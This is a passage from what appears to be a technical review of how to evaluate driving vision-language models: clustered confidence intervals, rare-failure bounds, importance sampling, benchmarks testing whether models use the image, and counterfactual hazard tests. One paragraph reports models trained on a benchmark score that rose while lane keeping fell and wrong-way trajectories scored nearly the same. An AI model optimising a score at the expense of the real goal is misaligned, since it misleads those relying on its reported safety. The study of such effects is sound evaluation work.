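If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 frames then carry as much information as about nine independent frames, and the interval grows to ±28 points. This is still too narrow, because 1.96 assumes that the tester knows how much approaches differ, and five approaches are too few to estimate this well. The t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.78 for five approaches, which widens the interval to about ±40 points. The five-trial tests with roadside images by Fernandez and colleagues are about as small as this example.

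Querying the model more often during an approach adds little information. At ten queries a second, a six-second approach supplies 60 frames, but with $\rho$ = 0.5 they carry only as much information as 1.97 independent frames, compared with 1.82 for ten frames. However many frames the tester adds, an approach can't provide more information than $1/\rho$ independent frames, which is two in this case. Doubling the number of approaches doubles the information.

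The 0.5 is only an assumption, so testers should estimate $\rho$ from their own data. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* says $\rho$ is usually between 0 and 0.2 for people in the same group, but frames of one pedestrian are probably much more alike than students in one class. Repeated runs of one task may be a closer comparison. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing with 13 runs per task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, which implies a $\rho$ between 0.12 and 0.95.

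### Intervals for a small test

Suppose the five approaches have ten frames each, and the model fails in 10, 10, 9, 7 and 2 frames respectively. The overall failure rate is 38 of 50 frames, or 76%, and the standard estimate of $\rho$ from these counts is 0.50. The 95% interval for the failure rate depends heavily on the method used to calculate it.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Frames treated as independent | 64–88% |
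| Clustered standard error, times 1.96 | 50–102% |
| Bootstrap of whole approaches | 46–98% |
| t-interval from the five approach-level averages | 34–118% |
| Wilson interval with the effective sample size and the t-value | 33–95% |

The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each approach before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{j}(f_{ij}-\hat p)\Big)^2},$$

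where $n$ is the total number of frames. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it whenever test questions come in related groups. On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. In the crosswalk example, more than two thirds of the sum under the square root comes from the approach with two failures. Without that approach the failure rate would be 90% and the interval much narrower, so the method is fragile with so few approaches.

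The cluster bootstrap draws five approaches at random from the five, with replacement, and keeps all the frames of each. One draw may include the second approach three times and the fifth not at all. The tester calculates the failure rate for each of several thousand draws and takes the middle 95% of those rates as the interval. Drawing single frames instead would ignore the similarity between frames from the same approach. In simulations of repeated blood tests on the same animals, *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* found that when the animals differed strongly, "95%" intervals from a bootstrap that ignored the repetition contained the true value only 63 to 82% of the time.

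Resampling whole approaches is also limited when the test includes only a few. Resampling five approaches with replacement gives only 126 different combinations, and none can include a kind of approach that the test missed. In *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, Flynn and Peters (2004) warn that a common version of the method is valid only with a large number of clusters (here, approaches).

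With few approaches, it is safer to calculate one failure rate per approach and apply the t-distribution to those five rates. Hall, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, describe such cluster-level summaries as a good choice for small numbers of clusters. The drawback is that the interval can include impossible values, and in the table it reaches 118%. The Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 100%, and calculating it with the effective sample size of nine gives a workable approximation.

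In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods on simulated data with known answers. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap both produced intervals that were too narrow on small tests. For clustered data, only a Bayesian model had the right coverage at every size they tried. This model gives each cluster its own failure probability and estimates from the data how much those probabilities vary.

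### Choosing what to resample

Approaches at the same crosswalk can also be related. If a tester drives 30 approaches at each of eight crosswalks, a confusing sign at one crosswalk affects all 30 approaches there. *ClusterBootstrap*, which describes a software package for the cluster bootstrap, explains that resampling should follow how the data were generated. A tester who first chose crosswalks and then drove approaches at each should therefore resample the crosswalks.

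Driving researchers increasingly resample whole scenes or sites instead of individual test results. *OccStress* (2025) resamples 150 scenes instead of 4,519 overlapping moments, and *PlanContext* (2026) resamples 5,911 scenes, keeping together all the test conditions built from each. But even a large benchmark can have few independent units. *Language2Drive* (2026) bases one set of intervals on 19 recordings, and Cercola and colleagues resample by site, with only six sites in each of their two simulated test sets.

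### Regression models

Testers who also want to know how darkness or speed affects the failure rate need a regression model that allows for clustering. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) estimate the average effect across all approaches and derive the uncertainty from the differences observed between clusters, so the tester doesn't have to describe the correlation correctly. But with few clusters the standard error is usually too small and varies a lot from sample to sample. *Missing binary outcomes under covariate‐dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials* therefore recommends at least 40 clusters, and Hall and colleagues recommend small-sample corrections when there are fewer than 40 to 50. GEE is unsuitable for a test with only five approaches.

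A mixed model adds a random term $u_i$ for each approach:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{night}_{ij} + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Approaches with a high $u_i$ are difficult for the model in all their frames. Testers can add another term for the site. According to Hall and colleagues, mixed models need corrections when there are fewer than about 30 to 40 clusters. Mixed models also assume that all clusters share the same pattern of correlation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single variance is only an approximation if some clusters are much more uniform than others.

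A safety report needs the average failure rate over all approaches, which is easy to confuse with the rate in a typical approach, where $u_i$ is zero. With $\sigma$ = 2, a model can have a failure rate of 10% in a typical approach but about 20% on average, because the difficult approaches raise the average.

### Comparing two models

When two models face the same approaches, testers should compare their results approach by approach. Suppose the old version of a model fails in 12 of 40 approaches and the new version fails in 6, all of them among the original 12. If the tester treats the two sets of results as separate tests, the improvement is 15 ± 18 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. If the tester pairs the results by approach, the improvement is 15 ± 12 points. Pairing removes the variation that arises because some approaches are harder than others for both versions.

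The same method works for counterfactual pairs. Theodoridis and colleagues calculate paired intervals for the effect of inserting a pedestrian or car into a scene. With the crossing pedestrian half a second ahead, no safety score they measured on one dataset changed by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

Even a large relative improvement can be weak evidence when failures are rare. *MOVER* (2026) compares planners on recorded scenes and counts plans that would end in a collision. Out of 15,357 checks, one version had 18 collisions and another had 29. The first had 38% fewer, but a difference this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the checks were independent. The evidence is weaker still because, as *MOVER* notes, the checks are not independent. Consecutive observations share a scene, and one plan can collide at several of the times checked.

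Comparing many models also produces false differences. Ten models make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear different at the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, corrects for the number of pairs.

### When the same input gives different outputs

When a model's output is random, repeated queries on the same input reduce one source of uncertainty, the randomness of the answer, but not the uncertainty from having tested only some approaches. If each approach gets $K$ runs, Miller's formula for the variance of the average becomes

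$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{N},$$

where $x$ is the model's failure probability in an approach, $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance between repeats and $N$ is the number of approaches. In Miller's example, difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is 1/6. A budget of 50 runs then gives ±14 points if the tester spends it on 50 different approaches, but ±21 points on ten approaches with five runs each. Repeats are still useful for diagnosis, because a model that fails in every run of one scenario has a different problem from one that fails occasionally in all of them.

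Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, unless zero is the setting under study. Temperature controls how varied a model's output is. Suppose a model should brake in a certain frame, and it recommends braking in 60% of its answers and keeping its speed in the other 40%. At zero temperature it would choose the more likely answer and brake every time, so the test would miss the 40% failure rate on that frame.

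Closed-loop test results vary even when the model is deterministic. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reruns scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real recordings, and finds that small differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic change the first plan by a few centimetres, which the loop then amplifies. The score of a single run has a standard deviation of 12 points on the same type of processor, but this noise changes the average over 420 scenarios by less than one point. A developer therefore learns little from rerunning one failed scenario and seeing it pass.

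The CARLA simulator can behave differently on repeated runs and doesn't record how many pedestrians it actually placed in the scene, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). Testers should check that the pedestrian was there before they count a run as a success. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) runs each CARLA variant with several random seeds and resamples the runs, so that the simulator's noise widens the interval.

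Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its failure rate. *TriDrive* (2026) distinguishes this variation from the uncertainty due to the choice of test clips. Variation between seeds matters for judging a training method, but the relevant uncertainty for a safety test of one finished model comes from the choice of clips.

### Rare failures

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true approach-level failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent approaches all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

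$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. The approximation is good above about 30 approaches. Five clean approaches give an upper bound of 45%, and 30 give about 10%. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 clean approaches, which take a little over eight hours in simulation at ten seconds each, or 500 hours on a test track at ten minutes each. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/$n$, and the tester needs about 4,700 approaches in total to reach one in a thousand.

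The approaches must also be independent. Three thousand clean frames from 300 approaches support a bound of 1%, not 0.1%. Three thousand approaches at 300 crosswalks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each crosswalk, count as about 545 independent ones, which gives a bound of 0.55%. Near-duplicates are a problem in this field. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only four were distinct. The others differed in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

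*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. In a driving test, this means asking how reliably the judge detects failures. If it misses 10% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/$n$ to 3/(0.9$n$), and the tester needs about 3,300 clean approaches instead of 3,000 to reach the same bound.

### Importance sampling

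Importance sampling estimates a small failure rate with fewer approaches by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ on the road and $Q(x)$ in the test, each result gets the weight $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if approach $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose one approach in a thousand involves a hidden pedestrian at night, and the model fails in 20% of these and in no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, so 1,000 ordinary approaches would probably contain no failures. If the tester instead includes a hidden pedestrian at night in half of the 1,000 approaches, about 100 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02%, with an interval of about ±0.004 points. Ordinary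 sampling would need about 550,000 approaches for the same precision. The unweighted failure rate in this test is 10%, which is 500 times the rate on the road, so a report must state which rate it gives.

The estimate is accurate only if $P(x)$ is. If hidden pedestrians at night are twice as common as the tester assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. Failures where the tester doesn't expect them can cause a larger error. An ordinary daytime approach has a weight of about 2, so one failure there would add 0.2 points and make the estimate eleven times as large. Seeing no such failure in 500 daytime approaches doesn't rule one out, and the narrow interval does not account for that possibility.

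*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies related methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. These methods found failures where ordinary random testing found none. Another method, subset simulation, splits a rare event into more common steps and estimates the probability of each step separately. If the car passes within two metres of the pedestrian in one run in ten, comes within one metre in a tenth of those, and makes contact in a tenth of those again, the collision rate is one in a thousand. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry practitioners report that they use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many parameters.

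### Tuning on the test set

All of these intervals assume that nobody used the test results to choose the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 30 approaches, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 20%. If the prompts fail independently, the best one will typically fail in only two approaches, and the developer will publish a failure rate of 7% instead of 20%. To avoid this, the developer should choose the prompt on one set of sites and measure the failure rate on others. Splitting the frames at random is not enough, because neighbouring frames from the same approach would end up in both sets.

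Testing at new sites doesn't help if developers train the model to raise the score itself. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained this way on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories on recorded scenes. For the smaller version of ReCogDrive, the training raised the score from 0.863 to 0.905, while a separate measure of lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802. The score also gives no weight to driving in the right direction. The researchers built 42 pairs of trajectories that differed in direction, and the wrong-side trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 m against traffic but scored almost the same. A failure rate that developers have used as a training target therefore needs to be reported with a second, independent measure.

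### A reporting table

Published failure rates for driving systems often lack the information needed to judge them, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also notes. The table below shows one possible complete entry for an invented crosswalk test. The last column shows which items come from published guidance and which are this report's proposals. Miller's guidance is about language-model tests in general, not driving.

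| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A 2.3, prompt 7; one answer per frame at the temperature used on the road | Temperature: Miller; rest proposed here |
| Test and outcome | Open-loop; unsafe recommendations, not collisions | Proposed here |
| Window | 30 m to 10 m from the pedestrian at 30 km/h (0.5 s delay, 6 m/s² braking) | Proposed here |
| Sampling interval | 0.5 s, five frames per approach | Proposed here |
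| Safe action | "Brake", "yield" or "stop"; refusals and unreadable answers count as failures | Proposed here |
| Judge and its error rate | Language model; against human labels, it wrongly flagged 5 of 250 safe outputs and missed 3 of 50 unsafe ones | Proposed here |
| Sites, approaches, frames | 40 crosswalks, 230 approaches, 1,150 frames | Number of clusters and questions: Miller |
| Baseline failure rate | Unnecessary braking in 23 of 1,150 frames (2.0%) in the same scenes without the pedestrian | Proposed here |
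| Frame-level failure rate | 92 of 1,150 (8.0%) | Proposed here |
| Approach-level failure rate | No safe recommendation in the whole window: 9 of 230 (3.9%) | Proposed here |
| Longest failure run | Five frames, in 9 approaches | Proposed here |
| 95% interval and method | Frames 5.0–11.5%, approaches 1.3–7.4%; bootstrap of whole crosswalks, 10,000 draws | Clustering: Miller; choice of unit: *ClusterBootstrap* |
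| Unavoidable cases | 8 approaches in which the pedestrian became recognisable less than 10 m away, reported separately | Proposed here, after Theodoridis and colleagues |
| Exclusions | 2 of 240 planned approaches, because of corrupted images | Proposed here |

The intervals in the table cover uncertainty from the choice of crosswalks but not from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs and misses 6% of unsafe ones, the corrected frame-level failure rate is (8 − 2)/(100 − 2 − 6), or 6.5%, and about 22 of the 92 reported failures are false alarms. The 2% is uncertain because it is based on five errors. If the judge's true false-alarm rate were 4.6%, the top of its 95% interval, the corrected frame-level failure rate would be 3.8%. Human reviewers could remove the false alarms in an afternoon by reading the 92 flagged outputs. Finding the failures that the judge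 missed would take longer, because they are among the other 1,058 outputs.

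## Do the models base their answers on what is on the road?

A model can have a low failure rate without basing its outputs on the image. For example, a model that recommended braking in every frame would pass every crosswalk frame with a pedestrian in it, even with the camera covered. Testers check whether a model uses the image by asking it questions about a scene, then removing the image, altering it or rewording the question. Unless otherwise noted, the numbers in this section count right and wrong answers, not unsafe plans or collisions.

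### What a test question looks like

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 question-answer pairs. One item shows the front camera view and asks how the object at image coordinates (480, 520) is moving. The options are "going ahead" (the correct answer), "turn left" and "turn right". Software compares the model's choice with the answer key. Other benchmarks use yes/no questions or free-text answers, which a judge has to grade.

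### How a model can score well without looking

Most vehicles in front of a car are going ahead, so a model can often get this item right without the image. In the driving dataset that DriveBench draws on, "going ahead" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's next movement, and a model could get that score by always giving this answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench.

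The question can also contain hints. The camera's name and the object's coordinates show roughly where the object is, and a vehicle at the edge of a side camera's view is more likely to be turning than one straight ahead.

Repeated wording gives away answers too. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, examined four benchmarks of questions about traffic accident videos. In one of them, MM-AU, the same answer phrase is correct 234 times. The researchers measure such shortcuts with two differences:

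$$\text{blind gap} = A_{\text{blind}} - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{visual gain} = A_{\text{video}} - A_{\text{blind}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy with or without the video and $K$ is the number of options. On MM-AU, four VLMs averaged 53% without the video and 49% with it, when guessing would give 20%. The blind gap is therefore 33 points and the visual gain is negative. On another benchmark, SUTD-TrafficQA, the same models averaged 31% without the video and 43% with it, so those questions do test whether a model uses what it sees.

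Some models also favour an answer option because of its position in the list. In *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 general-purpose models about videos of ordinary driving, crashes and near-crashes. They repeated each question with the correct option in every possible position and gave credit only if the model was right every time. Accuracy fell by 9 to 26 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 45% to 36%.

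### DriveBench: taking the image away

DriveBench tests 12 models in 17 settings: with the intact image, with the image degraded in one of 15 ways (such as by fog, darkness or a camera fault), and with no image. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects are moving.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
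| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with the image. Four of the seven models did about as well without it. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

The large drops are more reassuring. Qwen2-VL 72B and Phi-3 fell below the 33% expected from guessing among three options, possibly because they often declined to answer. That would be the right response to a missing image, although it counts as an error in the scoring.

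Equal averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4o could have answered some questions from the visual input and guessed others, and been right on different questions in the two settings. A tester should therefore compare the results question by question.

The damaged images produced a similar pattern. People's accuracy fell considerably, while that of most models barely changed. Fog would not affect a model that ignores the image, so stable accuracy is not necessarily a strength, although a conventional robustness test would count it as one. When the question mentioned the damage, such as by referring to a snowy day, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points and it more often replied that it could not tell.

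*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether models rely on visual evidence by asking each question twice, once with the views needed to answer it and once without. The model should abstain the second time. The best model without extra training answered 67% of questions correctly when it had the necessary views. It passed the full test on only 22% of questions, because it also had to abstain when those views were missing and locate the relevant objects. Extra training raised the pass rate to 63%.

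Both older and newer models can depend heavily on images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which uses non-driving images, GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it, and the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.3% and 54.2%. The small differences between scores with and without images in DriveBench may therefore have as much to do with the questions as with the age of the models.

### Six open models in 2026

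*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) extends the approach of DriveBench, which removes or damages the image, by also turning clear weather into bad weather and rewording the questions. The study tested six openly available models on 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images. One set concerns weather, for example whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Another concerns junctions, and a third covers where road users are, what they will do next and what the ego vehicle should do.

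A program derives the correct answers from existing labels, such as the time of day and the objects present. This makes the test reproducible, but the correct answer to whether a driver should slow down depends on a rule that people could reasonably dispute.

| Model | Weather accuracy | Junction accuracy | Position, prediction and planning accuracy | Answers that changed with the weather | Consistent after rewording | Accuracy on negated questions |
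|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 63.7% | 36.2% | 13.4% | 80.0% | 36.6% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 71.1% | 69.3% | 39.3% | 80.9% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 73.5% | 72.1% | 28.1% | 78.5% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 73.5% | 71.8% | 32.6% | 80.0% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 80.2% | 72.1% | 27.9% | 87.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 34.2% | 86.8% | 73.4% |

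The last three columns are for the weather questions.

When the researchers replaced the image with a blank, models often still gave confident driving recommendations, but sometimes refused to answer. The main text describes this result without giving scores, so DriveBench is more informative about the size of the effect.

With the image, SmolVLM also answered no too often on the weather questions. It was right 85.8% of the time when the correct answer was no but only 43.8% of the time when it was yes. PaliGemma had the same overall score, 66.7%, but was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was yes (67.8%) or no (65.8%). If asked whether a hazard requires action, SmolVLM would miss more than half of the hazards that require it.

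Judging from the published figures, the correct answer to the questions about position, prediction and planning is "yes" only about a quarter of the time. Always answering "no" would therefore score roughly 75%, better than five of the six models.

The researchers made fog, rain and snow versions of each of 24 clear daytime scenes. On average, the models changed their answer in 29% of comparisons. Moondream changed only 13%, which suggests that the weather had little influence on its answers. But the measure counts any change, right or wrong, and some answers should stay the same, such as whether the road has a traffic light. A higher rate is therefore not necessarily better, and 24 scenes are too few to establish a difference between PaliGemma (39%) and Qwen (34%).

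All six models scored higher on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. Gangisetty and colleagues see this as a sign that the models answer from habit, because the cautious answer is usually correct at night. This explanation fits Moondream, which tends to answer yes and scored 80% at night but 37% on clear days. It fits SmolVLM less well, which tends to answer no but also did better at night. Night scores may instead be higher because darkness is easy to recognise.

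**Reworded questions.** The models usually gave the same answers when the weather questions were paraphrased, with 79 to 87% consistency. Adding "not" was a bigger problem for LLaVA-OneVision, which scored 44% on the negated questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. If it had ignored the word completely, it would have been right only on the questions it originally got wrong, or about 22%, so the word had some effect. Qwen scored nearly as well on negated questions as on the originals. On the questions about position, prediction and planning, consistency after a paraphrase fell to 55–61%, and accuracy on negated questions ranged from 41 to 57%.

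A car that always sends its model the same prompt may never use a negated question, so poor results on negation do not directly estimate errors on the road. They are still a reason to doubt how well the model processes language.

On the spatial questions, accuracy ranged from 48 to 75% for where road users are and from 51 to 62%, barely better than chance, for what the ego vehicle should do. The junction questions show a similar gap between recognising objects and judging danger. PaliGemma scored 78% on perception and 38% on hazards, but InternVL3 scored 87% and 81%, so not every model has a large gap.

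### Several frames instead of one

A single image rarely shows whether a vehicle is braking, so Brusnicki and colleagues, whose tests cover over 2,600 scenarios, also varied the number of frames given to the models. Going from one frame to three or four raised accuracy by 31.5% in relative terms, but adding more frames did not improve it further. Arranging the frames in a row worked better than arranging them in a square grid, and combining them in one picture worked 6% better than sending them separately.

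The researchers always kept the frames in chronological order, so their results don't show whether the models use that order. Reversing the sequence would be a simple test. A car that was speeding up would then appear to slow down, and a model that gave the same answer both ways would not be using the order.

The detailed results suggest the models struggle to compare frames. The researchers score each category with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The models scored 0.61 to 0.90 on traffic lights, which are visible in a single frame, but 0.07 to 0.25 on whether the ego vehicle was accelerating or braking. People scored 0.27 to 0.40 on the same question. A car can measure its own acceleration without a VLM, but a model needs a similar skill to notice that the car ahead is braking.

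People found the task hard too. The best model answered 57% of the questions correctly, while five people who saw the frames as an animation scored 62 to 65%. Three others saw the same still collages as the models, and their listed scores are 54, 57 and 63%. The 63% may be a mistake, because every figure in that row matches the row for a participant who saw animations, and the text gives 56% as the best collage score. If so, the people who saw collages did no better than the best model. The answer key comes from written captions rather than vehicle sensors, so some answers marked wrong may be right.

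### Asking about the action

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows each scene from perception to action, because questions about objects and weather alone leave out the decision that matters for safety. It has 6,650 questions of six types. The table shows the answers for one example image and GPT-4.1's scores across the benchmark. High-risk scenes are those that human raters scored at least 4 out of 5 for danger.

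| Question | Answer for the example image | All scenes | High-risk scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most to the decision? | traffic light | 67% | 80% |
| What state is it in? | green | 74% | 69% |
| What are the weather and light conditions? | daytime | 93% | 93% |
| Which special conditions could affect the decision? | heavy traffic | 46% | 49% |
| What is the best action? | drive straight | 57% | 72% |
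| How risky would it be to speed up? | moderate risk | 52% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 would look far more capable on a test that ended with the weather question than on one that asked what to do. The last question shows whether the model recognises that a particular alternative is dangerous, which a choice of best action cannot show.

The improvement in high-risk scenes is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues suggest that large models make better use of obvious danger cues, but a habit of recommending slowing down would also raise the score, because slowing down is probably the correct answer more often in dangerous scenes.

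Tang and colleagues also tested whether models pick out the details that matter for a decision and ignore the rest. They made 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes and checked whether a model chose the best action in both. LLaVA 7B chose correctly for 45% of the individual images but never for both images in a pair. A model that gave both images the same answer would show this pattern if the correct answers differed. The best model, LLaVA 72B, got 21% of the pairs right. These pairs resemble counterfactual pairs, but the scenes can differ in more than the hazard.

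### What a pass or a fail shows

These tests are inexpensive to run. Gangisetty and colleagues ran theirs on a single RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card. The tests can also cover rare events without staging them, since Zeng and colleagues use recordings of real crashes.

They can also help locate an error. If a model misses the pedestrian, developers should look at perception first. If it identifies her but recommends driving on, the problem probably comes later. Tang and colleagues also trained a model to label faults in written reasoning automatically, but its labels exactly matched the human ones in only 65% of cases, so developers should check such labels before relying on them.

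A model that is much more accurate with the image than without it is using something in the image, but that could be the darkness of the sky rather than the pedestrian. Stronger evidence comes from a counterfactual pair, two images that differ only in whether the pedestrian is present, if the model's answer changes correctly between them. Even then, the model may identify a hazard in its answer and still plan to drive on.

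If a model scores equally well without the image, its score is not evidence that it can see the road. It may still be able to, because the questions may have been too easy to guess. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the planned path is unsafe, because the path may not depend on the answer.

Most of these results also concern general-purpose models not built for driving, including all six models in the study by Gangisetty and colleagues and all those tested by Brusnicki and colleagues. DriveBench includes two driving models, DriveLM and Dolphins, and their results are mixed. On planning questions, where a language model graded the answers out of 100, DriveLM scored 69 with the image and 65 without it, while Dolphins scored 53 with it and 61 without. But on questions about what would happen next, DriveLM's score fell from 44 to 5 without the image.

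Training for driving does not guarantee better answers. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about dangerous and ordinary scenes recorded by eight cameras. Human experts scored 96%, the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 scored 67%, and the driving model OpenDriveVLA scored 53%. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar questions raised its score from 62% to 73%.

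Yu and colleagues also added the questions about danger to training on recorded trajectories. This reduced the average distance between the model's planned path and the reference path over five seconds from 4.23 to 3.81 metres, though this distance doesn't measure whether the plans would avoid a pedestrian.

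## Do the models brake for hazards they have recognised?

A model can identify a pedestrian correctly and still plan to drive into her. Testers can't detect this by asking the model about the image, so they examine its planned trajectory and how it changes when they add or remove a hazard.

### How a counterfactual pair isolates the hazard

In an ordinary recording, the car's falling speed can show that the human driver is braking for a pedestrian, so a model that brakes there may be responding to the pedestrian or continuing the slowdown. A counterfactual pair changes only the hazard and keeps the speed history, the route instruction and the rest of the image the same, so any difference between the two plans must come from the hazard. If the model's output is random, the tester also has to use the same random seed for both versions or average over many plans.

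Suppose a model plans to travel 30 m in the next four seconds on a clear road, and 29 m when a pedestrian is standing 12 m ahead. The model has reacted to her, but its planned path still runs through her. Testers therefore need to check both how much the plan changed and whether the new plan is safe.

### ReactBench-AD

Theodoridis and colleagues built their pairs from 3,228 scenes in NAVSIM and 1,045 in an NVIDIA dataset. They rendered a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images, including the earlier frames that some models receive. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. They placed each object where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later in the recording, so a car that drove on as recorded would hit it.

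The six models were four VLAs (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) and two "world-action models", DriveWAM and SimWAM, which developers adapt from video-generation networks. A plan counts as safe if its first four seconds contain no collision for which the ego vehicle would be at fault. On NAVSIM, the car must also stay on the drivable surface. The safety change is

$$\Delta P = P(y^{E}) - P(y^{O}),$$

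where $y^{E}$ is the plan made with the object visible, $y^{O}$ is the plan made from the original images, and $P$ is the share of plans that are safe. The researchers score both plans with the object in place, so $P(y^{O})$ is what would happen if the model ignored it. A model that never reacts has a safety change of zero, even if some of its plans happen to miss the object.

The trajectory invariance rate is the share of pairs in which the two plans are nearly identical:

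$$\text{TIR}_\epsilon = \text{share of pairs with } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y^{E}_t - y^{O}_t\rVert < \epsilon,$$

where $T$ is the number of points compared along the plans and $\epsilon$ is a distance such as 5 cm.

The table gives the safety change in percentage points with the object two seconds ahead, which was usually the easiest case.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
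|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.6 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 in the NVIDIA scenes with a standing pedestrian. Only 2.3% of its plans would have been safe if it had ignored her, and 38% were safe when it could see her. With the pedestrian one second ahead, the share of safe plans changed by only about five percentage points, although firm braking could still have prevented those collisions.

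The NVIDIA scenes are a fairer test of the Alpamayo models than NAVSIM, where these models received fewer cameras and more widely spaced frames than usual. The other four models were trained on NAVSIM, so unfamiliar cameras can't explain their results. In 35% of the pairs with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's two plans were less than 5 cm apart on average.

Some unsafe plans would still have made the collision less severe. In the NVIDIA scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 reduced the speed at contact by up to 10 km/h, while the four models trained on NAVSIM never reduced it by as much as 2 km/h.

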